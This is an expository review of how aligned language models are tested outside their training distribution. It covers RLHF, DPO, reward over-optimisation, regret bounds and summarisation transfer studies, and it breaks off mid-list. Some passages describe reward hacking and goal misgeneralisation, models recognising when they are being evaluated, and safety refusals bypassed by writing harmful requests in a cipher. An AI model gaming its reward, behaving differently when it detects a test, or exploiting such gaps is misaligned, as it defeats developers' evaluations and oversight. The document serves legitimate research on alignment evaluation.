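# Testing aligned language models outside their training distribution with human and AI judges

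## Alignment training, its own test set, and what lies outside it

A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, the model can write fluently, but it may answer a question with more questions, make up facts or help with a crime. Alignment training is any further training that developers add to make the model behave as they or its users intend, usually helpfully, honestly and safely.

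Developers often test an aligned model on data similar to its training data, but people then use it for other things. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing measures how well the model performs on material that differs from its training data in topic, task, format, language, setting or standard of judgement. Such material rarely comes with ready-made scores, so people or other AI systems have to judge the model's answers.

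### From example answers to preferences

The best-known version of the recipe produced InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers wrote the answers they would want to see for some 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

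Comparing answers is often easier than writing them, so the next stage collects preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one labelled. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking can be split into pairs. The team used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers the labellers would prefer. The reward model replaces the human rater in the last stage because there are far too many answers for people to read.

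That last stage uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the model towards the ones that score well. Developers subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the model's answers become more probable than they were under the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), whose method InstructGPT follows, explains that the penalty mainly serves to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. Outside that range, the model can get high scores for answers that people dislike, a problem known as reward over-optimisation.

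*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly count for more. Like PPO, DPO aims for high reward with limited drift from the starting model. Because the model generates no new answers during training, DPO takes less compute than PPO but learns only from answers collected beforehand.

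### The held-out split

To check the result, developers set part of the data aside before training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They held out 2,185 preference pairs, a fifth of the total, and removed from the training set any pair whose prompt also appeared in the test set. The three models trained with standard DPO gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one in 84% to 89% of test pairs. This is an in-distribution score because the test pairs were drawn from the same source as the training pairs, and in the same way.

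Testing on held-out data detects memorisation, because a model that had only memorised its training pairs would do badly on the held-out ones. But if a model relies on a quirk of the data source, such as its mix of topics or a habit of its labellers, the test won't show this, because the held-out data have the same quirk.

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They also recruited new labellers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. This is decent evidence against overfitting to the original 40. However, the prompts came from the same service and were over 96% English, and the new labellers came from the same vendors. OpenAI acknowledges in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the procedure aligns the model to its labellers and researchers, and does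 not guarantee alignment with any broader group.

In their safety experiment, Kumar and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the training data. The five methods scored within about three points of each other on the held-out pairs. On AdvBench, an outside collection of harmful requests, one of the models (Qwen3-8B) gave harmful answers to between 10% and 46% of requests, depending on the method. Part of the contrast may come from the measures, because ranking two finished answers is a different task from writing one. Even so, the held-out scores gave almost no basis for choosing a method.

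### How a test can differ from training

Distribution shift occurs when test data follow a different distribution from training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts into three standard categories: covariate shift, where the inputs change; label shift, where the proportions of the outcomes change; and concept shift, where the correct output for the same input changes. These categories were developed for classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. A model that writes its own answers, and may act on them, can also face other kinds of shift.

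The simplest case is a change in prompts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million real user queries to OpenAI's models, to build 192 pairings in which the training and test prompts came from different months, user groups or places. They fine-tuned 81 models and compared each one, on the test prompts, with a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test. The models trained on a different source lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group differed, whereas evenly matched models would lose 50% or a little less. These were fairly small models that had learnt to follow instructions from this data alone, so a large general assistant may well lose less often.

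Even when the prompts stay the same, answers can change because training changes the model that writes them. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers but is then used to score those of a different model. They therefore kept collecting human labels during training. Labellers preferred the Reddit post summaries of the model trained with fresh labels 71% of the time, but fresh labels made no difference for simple matters of style. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their models and data roughly every week. This drift doesn't always make a reward unreliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average value of a reward designed to track its own uncertainty never exceeded the model's true accuracy, over 25,600 answers per run. Those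 answers could be checked against an answer key, which is not available for most chat.

What counts as a good answer can change too. Bai and colleagues trained some preference models (their name for reward models) mainly on helpfulness and others mainly on harmlessness, and each kind did much worse than chance on the other quality. A score below chance means that the model had learnt to prefer the wrong answers. For example, a full answer to a request for help with a robbery is helpful but harmful. Datasets can also use the same labels for different standards. Kumar and colleagues found that "chosen" in one popular safety dataset meant only the safer of two answers, and their AI judge rated 82% of the chosen answers unsafe. In another dataset, "rejected" meant the less helpful answer, and 87% of the rejected answers were safe.

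An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only replies. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model describing what it would do in a scenario differs from an agent in that scenario in its inputs, possible actions, interactions with the environment and internal processing. They conclude that the descriptions are unlikely to represent how the agent behaves, and that alignment training that relies on similar material has the same weakness. Their argument is about what such tests can measure, and experiments are needed to determine the size of the difference.

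A test may also differ from ordinary use just because the model can tell it is a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) treat it as a capability, separate from the propensity to act on it. They showed 12 models a pool of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. The models' AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Here, AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly picked test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly picked real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

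Li and colleagues regard such figures as an upper bound because they asked the question directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that sorting transcripts also does not show whether a model recognised the test while answering it. Findings on how test awareness affects behaviour are mixed. The same paper cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which raising or lowering test awareness inside models changed their safety-related behaviour, by amounts and in directions that varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of awareness in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. The risk to validity is worth checking for, but a test may still be useful even if the model recognises it.

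### Showing that a dataset is out of distribution

Researchers have often called a dataset out of distribution because it has a different name or topic. Seegmiller and Preum criticize earlier robustness studies for assuming a distribution shift without measuring it. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a simple way to measure it. Equal numbers of training prompts and new prompts are labeled by origin, shuffled, and split into two parts. A classifier is trained on one part to predict each prompt's origin, then tested on the other. If the two sources are alike, the classifier should do no better than guessing, so a significance test is used to test whether its accuracy is above chance.

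Kumar and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish the prompts in their three outside safety benchmarks from the training prompts. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, which separated the benchmark prompts from the training prompts with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. When they split the training prompts in half and tried to tell the halves apart, the AUC was 0.503, which shows that the method does not find differences where there are none. They also found that the mix of harms had changed, with kinds that made up 14% of the training prompts making up 39% of the test prompts.

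An AUC near 0.5 means only that this classifier, with this representation of the text, found no difference between the two sources. A better classifier might find one. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) shows that twice a classifier's accuracy margin over 50% can be smaller than the true distance between the two sources, but never larger.

An AUC near 1 also does not mean that the model will do badly, since the classifier may have picked up on punctuation or length. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) noted that data shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. They proposed getting correct labels for the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new source, then checking the model's accuracy on them. A classifier that reads only prompts cannot detect a new standard of judgement or a change in the trained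 model's answers, so those shifts have to be argued case by case.

### Win rate, failure rate and generalisation gap

The usual measure of answer quality is the win rate. A judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer to the same prompt and picks the better one. The win rate is wins divided by wins plus losses, excluding ties. For safety, researchers more often report a failure rate, which is the share of answers that break a stated rule, such as by helping with a harmful request. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, define the generalisation gap as the score on the training source minus the score on the new source. A positive gap means the model does worse on the new source if the score is a win rate, but better if it is a failure rate.

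An invented example shows why the gap matters. A company trains two models on questions from broadband customers. It tests each model on 500 held-out questions from the same customers, then on 500 questions that tenants sent to a housing association. Each test produces 50 ties.

| | Broadband customers (training source) | Tenants (new source) | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 324 wins, 126 losses: 72% | 207 wins, 243 losses: 46% | 26 points |
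| Model B | 288 wins, 162 losses: 64% | 270 wins, 180 losses: 60% | 4 points |

Model A wins by eight points on the training source and loses by fourteen on the new one. Each rate has a sampling error of four to five points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. A company that tested only on its held-out split would give the tenants the worse model.

A model that scored 40% on both sources would have a gap of zero but be worse than either A or B, so the gap has to be reported with the score on the new source. The gap also depends on the difficulty of the new source and the quality of its reference answers, as well as on the model's weakness. Karouzos and colleagues measured a gap of 29 points between Reddit posts and news articles for Llama-3.1-8B before any alignment training. Comparing two models on the same new prompts, against the same references, avoids most of this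 problem.

### People, AI judges, and both

All these numbers depend on who judges the answers. People are the obvious choice, since the model is meant to serve them, but they are slow and costly, and they don't always agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to use the same people whose preferences shaped the model, because good marks from them show that the model fits their judgements, including any shortcuts they take, but not whether those judgements capture what matters.

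An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. Karouzos and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the judge and shuffled the order of the two answers, since a judge may favour an answer because of its position. An AI judge can evaluate thousands of answers cheaply, but it too may make more errors on unfamiliar material.

In human-plus-AI evaluation, an AI judge labels many answers and people label some of the same ones. Researchers use the answers with both labels, called the calibration sample, to estimate how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge all their safety results. Two of them also labelled 200 of the answers to the outside benchmarks without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 93% of these answers, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had labelled a harmful answer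 as safe.

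## Theory: why a good score on familiar data need not hold elsewhere

A model's failure rate on held-out data can be used to put a limit on its failure rate in a new setting. Suppose the model fails on a share e of training-like inputs, and no input is more than M times as common in the new setting as in the old one. At worst, every input the model gets wrong becomes M times as common, so the model fails on at most M × e of the new inputs.

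With e = 1% and M = 50, the limit is 50%. The broadband company's model from the earlier example could reach it. Suppose 1% of the company's customers' questions are about formal complaints, and the model answers all of those badly and everything else well. It passes 99% of the held-out questions. If half of the tenants' questions are about formal complaints, it answers half of the tenants' questions badly.

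If the training data contain no inputs of some kind, M is infinite for that kind and there is no limit. The model may handle such inputs perfectly or fail on all of them, and its held-out score will be the same. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a bound that allows for this. It multiplies the training error by a factor C and adds the share of new cases that the data cover too thinly for that factor to apply. For instance, 20% of the tenants' questions might be of a kind that no broadband customer ever asked, and each other kind might be at most five times as common as before. A model with a 1% failure rate on the broadband questions would then fail on at most 5 × 1% + 20% = 25% of the tenants' questions.

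These limits are hard to calculate for real text. Almost every prompt is unique, so researchers have to group prompts into kinds before they can compare frequencies. The limits then hold only if the model fails equally often within each kind in both settings, and nobody can check that without labels from the new setting.

Reward models have the same problem. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) proved a bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The average predicted reward can differ from the average true reward by at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient grows as the new prompts and answers move away from the training distribution. For example, if the error is 0.05 and the coefficient is 6, the bound is 0.3. The coefficient averages over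 inputs, so one very rare input affects it less than it affects M. But the bound fails if the new setting includes anything that the training distribution could not produce.

Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. If the prompts contribute 2 and the answers 3, the coefficient is at most 6. Alignment training can raise the factor for answers even if the prompts stay the same.

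### Reward over-optimisation

Over-optimisation sets in gradually. A reward model rates some answers too high and others too low. Training moves the language model towards answers with high scores, which include both good answers and overrated ones. Early in training, much of the rise in score reflects better answers. Later, the language model writes answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's data. The reward model makes larger errors on these answers, and training favours the ones it overrates. The score keeps rising while the true quality levels off and then falls.

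*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that training with a drift penalty reweights the starting model's answers by an exponential function of their reward. A very rare answer can therefore become common if its reward is high enough.

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from the 6-billion-parameter model.

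They optimised with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer y to a prompt x, compare its probability under the optimised model, π, with its probability under the starting model, π₀. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, over answers that the optimised model gives:

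KL = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The KL divergence between the optimised model and the original is zero if the two are identical. If every answer the optimised model gives is ten times as probable as before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

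Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, a is how fast the true reward rises at first, and b is how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). At d = a/b the gain is back to zero. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), though its formula probably fails near d = 0, where the slope is infinite.

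The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Random error alone would not produce the fall in true reward. If the score were the true reward plus independent noise, selecting high scores would partly select for noise. But if both were normally distributed with equal variance, half of the gain in score would be a gain in true reward, so the true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to reward models failing outside their training distribution. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. The language model then writes answers well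 beyond the length at which longer answers stop being better.

Their setup leaves out an error that real labellers sometimes make, which is choosing answers that only appear to be what they want. We cannot measure how much harm this does by using a simulated truth.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but researchers later found a similar fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose as the models moved away from their starting point, then fell. With weak drift penalties, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally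 well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

### Low error without low regret

Regret is the true reward lost by using a given model in place of the best available one. A reward model with a very small average error can still produce a language model with large regret.

Suppose one bad answer makes up one in 10,000 of the answers in a reward model's training data. The reward model scores it 1, although its true reward is 0. The model scores all the other answers correctly, and the best of them is worth 0.9. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but a language model that maximises the score always gives the bad answer, so its regret is 0.9. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' bound, because the coverage coefficient is 100, and 100 × 0.01 is 1, the full width of the reward scale.

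More data does not always make a reward model better at picking answers. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. They assumed that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. As the number of comparisons grows, the estimated reward converges on the true one, provided that error is measured in a way that gives little weight to whatever the comparisons hardly cover. But they also constructed a case with four possible answers in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are.

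Such failures can occur only when the data cover some answers thinly and the language model is free to favour those answers. Tang and colleagues' bound implies that, for a model that maximises the predicted reward, regret is at most the reward model's error times the sum of two coverage coefficients, one for that model and one for the best model. If both coefficients are small, low error guarantees low regret.

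Zhu and colleagues proposed a remedy called pessimism, which assigns each answer a reward near the bottom of the range the data support, so an answer with few comparisons needs strong evidence to win. In the four-answer case, regret then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. The general guarantee requires the data to cover the best answers well. The exact method may not work directly with neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues see the drift penalty in InstructGPT as an approximation to it.

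### What preference pairs leave open in DPO

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues showed that a model trained with DPO contains a reward model of its own. They started from the goal that PPO pursues, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the drift penalty. For any reward r, the model that best meets this goal is

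π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) is impractical because it requires summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The remaining term, β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], is DPO's implicit reward. DPO trains the language model so that the implicit rewards fit the labelled preferences.

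Only differences within pairs count, so the labels do little to constrain answers outside the pairs. For example, if labellers preferred answer A to answer B and never saw answer C, their labels would do little to constrain C.

| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| One trained model | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Another trained model | 10% | 1% | 89% |

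The two trained models score equally well under DPO because A is ten times as probable as B in both. But if C is harmful, one of them is far worse than the starting model.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) proved that a DPO-type objective can have infinitely many equally good solutions that give weight to unseen answers. Their simplest case has two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, training moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. A real network cannot set the probability of each answer separately, so its solution depends partly on how it generalises from one answer to another.

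PPO is partly protected because it applies the drift penalty to newly generated answers, where a surge in C would show up. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods such as DPO need data with global coverage to guarantee that they reach the best model. Partial coverage is enough for reinforcement learning that generates its own answers.

Implicit rewards can also depend too much on exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with explicit reward models, which calculate a score from the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer. The team used eight handwritten answers to train both kinds to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement. Both ranked those answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit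 ones got only about 2% right because they almost always preferred disagreement.

Razin and colleagues traced this to the training updates, which can lower the reward of an answer that says the same thing as the preferred one in different words. When the subject changed, for example from general chat to maths or code, implicit rewards did at least as well as explicit ones. However, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured larger accuracy drops across datasets for implicit rewards than for explicit ones, so the comparison may depend on the kind of shift.

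### Several rules that fit the same labels

Even with good coverage, the labels may fit more than one rule. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 95% of a company's preference pairs. A reward model that uses only length then scores 95% on held-out pairs. On a new source where the shorter answer is better in 70% of pairs, it scores 30%. Similarly, if the accurate answers in the training data also sound confident, a model may learn to reward confidence instead of accuracy.

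Answer length is a real example. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length predicted its implicit reward much better for their 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better under tighter drift limits. They suspect that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimisation, so length was not the only problem.

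Rare counterexamples in the training data may not stop a model from learning the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model stays capable in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average value can allow this. In practice, training stops slightly short of the best possible average. If the intended goal and a substitute conflict in only one training case in 1,000, ignoring the conflict may lower the average by less than that shortfall. The model then fails when such conflicts become common.

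The same paper proves that training to minimise worst-case regret avoids the problem, because a rare case can then count as much as a common one. But developers still need to include training cases where the two goals conflict, and they may not know what the substitute goal is.

### Abilities that safety training never covered

Pretraining usually covers a far wider range of material than alignment training. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues describe alignment as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. The examples used for that selection may not cover some of those abilities.

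For example, a model might learn to read a simple cipher during pretraining, while all its safety examples are in plain English. It may have learnt to refuse harmful requests in any form, or only those in plain English. Both rules fit the safety data perfectly. A harmful request in the cipher would show which rule the model learnt, but a held-out test in plain English would not. The basic bound doesn't help either, since the safety data contain no requests in the cipher.

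A model that couldn't read the cipher would be safe from this attack, so a new ability can create a new gap in safety training. Using tools is another such ability, which is one reason to test agents separately from chatbots.

### Reasons to expect better

A strong drift penalty gives some protection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the best model implies that no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it was. For β = 0.5 the limit is about 7 times, which can keep the basic bound useful. For β = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times, which is practically no limit. A strong penalty also limits real improvement. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't measurably improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty also doesn't protect against a change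 in prompts.

Another weakness is that the penalty measures distance from the starting model, while the labelled answers may have come from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analysed a case with three possible answers, where the data cover the best answer well but include a bad one only once. People's choices vary, so the bad answer may win its only comparison by luck. DPO and several related methods then give it too much weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, there is at least about a 10% chance that the regret exceeds 0.15, however large the dataset. In another case, a good answer loses by luck, and training makes a good starting model worse. Rashidinejad and Tian conclude that reward hacking can occur even when the model has moved little from its starting point.

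Developers can also keep the reward model up to date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains it as the language model changes, giving more weight to labelled answers that the current model is more likely to write. The method improved results on summarisation and chat without new labels. Collecting new labels should help too. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting training into k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, would add b × d × log k to the final reward, or about 1.4 × b × d for four rounds. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which the team did not test.

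Broader data lower M and can include pairs that separate the intended rule from its substitutes, such as pairs in which the longer answer is worse. But adding more comparisons helps slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if the model is allowed to move far enough from its starting point. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The rule fitted well in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. In their theory, comparisons help with a prompt only if they involve answers relevant to it, so more data on broadband may do little for tenants.

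Perhaps the most hopeful reply is that training does not select at random among the rules that fit the data. Pretraining may already have given a model a concept of harm, and safety training may only need to connect refusal to it. Razin and colleagues' analysis of explicit reward models supports a version of this idea. When they held the internal representations fixed, training on a pair of answers raised the reward of a new answer if the new answer's representation was more like that of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. That can explain why the explicit models did so well on paraphrases. The same mechanism could extend a refusal to a request in cipher, if the model represents it much like the English version. But it could equally extend a preference for length or a confident tone, and the explicit models did lose some accuracy when ordinary chat answers were paraphrased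 or translated.

This theory shows that failure outside the training distribution is possible, but not how often it happens. The bounds describe the worst case, and the proofs use examples built to fail. A model with a 1% failure rate among broadband customers and an M of 50 could fail between none and half of the tenants. Only tests on tenants' questions can narrow that range.

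## Experiments that train on one dataset and test on another

To find out how much of a gain carries over, researchers train models on one dataset and score them on another that was not used in alignment training. Most of the controlled studies of answer quality train on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters, and test on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with the highlights that the news sites published beside them. Both call for a summary, but the posts are informal and personal, while the articles are formal and more than twice as long on average.

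### Human raters and news articles

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries with SFT, then used human comparisons to train it further with PPO. On Reddit posts, people preferred the PPO model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

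The team then gave the models news articles without any further training, and labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Summary of a news article | Average rating | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 4.60 | 142 |
| SFT on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| SFT, then PPO, on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| SFT on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| The news site's highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
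| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

Training this model to imitate Reddit summaries did not improve its summaries of news articles. The same training raised the score of a smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly, from 4.11 to 4.26. PPO closed 85% of the gap between the model trained to imitate Reddit summaries and a model trained on news. The PPO model's summaries were much shorter, which probably lowered its score, since labellers tended to rate longer summaries higher.

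This is good evidence that preference training can carry over to another dataset, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The PPO model had learnt from thousands of hours of labellers' work that the SFT model never saw. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required similar effort to collect example summaries for SFT, which they could not afford.

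In the bottom two rows, labellers rated the opening sentences of an article well above the highlights that researchers treat as the correct summary. The team examined the 20 cases out of 143 where labellers preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because they assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information not in the article. This matters for every later study that uses these articles, because a model can beat the highlights without being very good.

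Preference training can also make a model worse at tasks outside the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on public datasets for standard language tasks, and the largest models trained with PPO consistently lost performance. Mixing some pretraining text into the PPO stage made the decline smaller.

### SFT, PPO and best-of-16

Later studies used AI judges for most of the rating. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) again trained on Reddit and tested on news, this time with Meta's LLaMA 7B. It compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. GPT-4 judged each summary against the reference.

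Best-of-16 did best on both datasets, followed by PPO and then SFT, and all three did worse on news than on Reddit. Their generalisation gaps were similar, so PPO did better than SFT on news because it was already better on Reddit.

The same team also tested general assistants from AlpacaFarm, a public research toolkit. These assistants had been trained on machine-written instructions, and the in-distribution test used new instructions written in the same way. The two out-of-distribution tests were AlpacaEval, which gathers prompts from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, in which each prompt requires several steps, often with each building on the last.

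PPO beat SFT on all three test sets. The two methods had about the same generalisation gap on AlpacaEval, but PPO's was much smaller on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues conclude in their abstract that preference training generalises better than SFT, particularly as the shift grows. In their discussion, they are more cautious and call the results mixed once scores on the training source are taken into account. I agree with the more cautious reading, since the growing advantage depends largely on one dataset.

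They also found that the choice of measure can hide a difference. When GPT-4 compared the PPO and SFT answers directly, PPO's win rate was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the training source. Comparing each model's answers separately with a reference answer had shown no such change.

### Checking the judge on the new data

If GPT-4 makes different errors when judging news than when judging Reddit posts, part of the measured gap between the two comes from the judge. Researchers sometimes check an AI judge against people only on data from the training distribution, then trust it on other data. Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments of summaries on both datasets. GPT-4 agreed with existing human preference labels 71.7% of the time on Reddit posts and 65.5% on news, about as often as human labellers agree with one another.

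They also had two people label the models' summaries for 25 posts and 25 articles. The figures below show the share of summaries that each kind of judge preferred to the reference.

| Judge | Reddit, PPO | Reddit, SFT | News, PPO | News, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

On news, GPT-4 rated PPO well ahead of SFT, while people saw no difference. GPT-4's 16-point lead for PPO amounts to only four summaries out of 25, so this does not overturn the main result. But it shows that a judge can agree with people fairly often and still be seriously biased. GPT-4 and the labellers agreed on 72% of the verdicts on SFT's news summaries, yet the labellers gave SFT a win rate 22 points higher than GPT-4 did. For that to happen, people must have preferred SFT's summary while GPT-4 preferred the reference in about 25% of all comparisons, and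 the reverse in only about 3%.

The two win rates for PPO's news summaries differed by only six points. An error that affects one method more than another can change their ranking, so a human check needs to cover the new source and every model being compared.

### Reward models on new data

Reward models trained on Reddit summaries have transferred fairly well to news summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit comparisons agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news comparisons, while the labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 62.4%. In the later LLaMA experiments, accuracy fell from 75.8% on Reddit to 71.6% on news. Kirk and colleagues point out that people also agree less about news summaries, which lowers the highest accuracy any reward model could reach, so the drop caused by changing datasets may be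 close to zero.

Their best-of-16 result supports this. In best-of-16, the SFT model writes the candidate summaries and the reward model chooses among them. If both models had got worse on news, the gap should have been larger than for SFT alone, but it was the same. The loss therefore apparently came from the SFT model.

A reward model can agree with people on average and still be biased. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time because it had learnt to favour longer summaries.

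These are all explicit reward models. In the experiments of Lin, Seto and colleagues, DPO's implicit reward lost more accuracy across datasets than explicit reward models did. But a later comparison of DPO and PPO, on the same Reddit posts and news articles, gives little evidence that DPO does worse than PPO on new data.

### Six methods on the same shift

Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with six methods each, including SFT, DPO and PPO. They started from the pretrained versions so that no earlier alignment training could affect the results.

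- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs.
- Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to ordinary imitation of the better answer and does not measure drift from a starting model.
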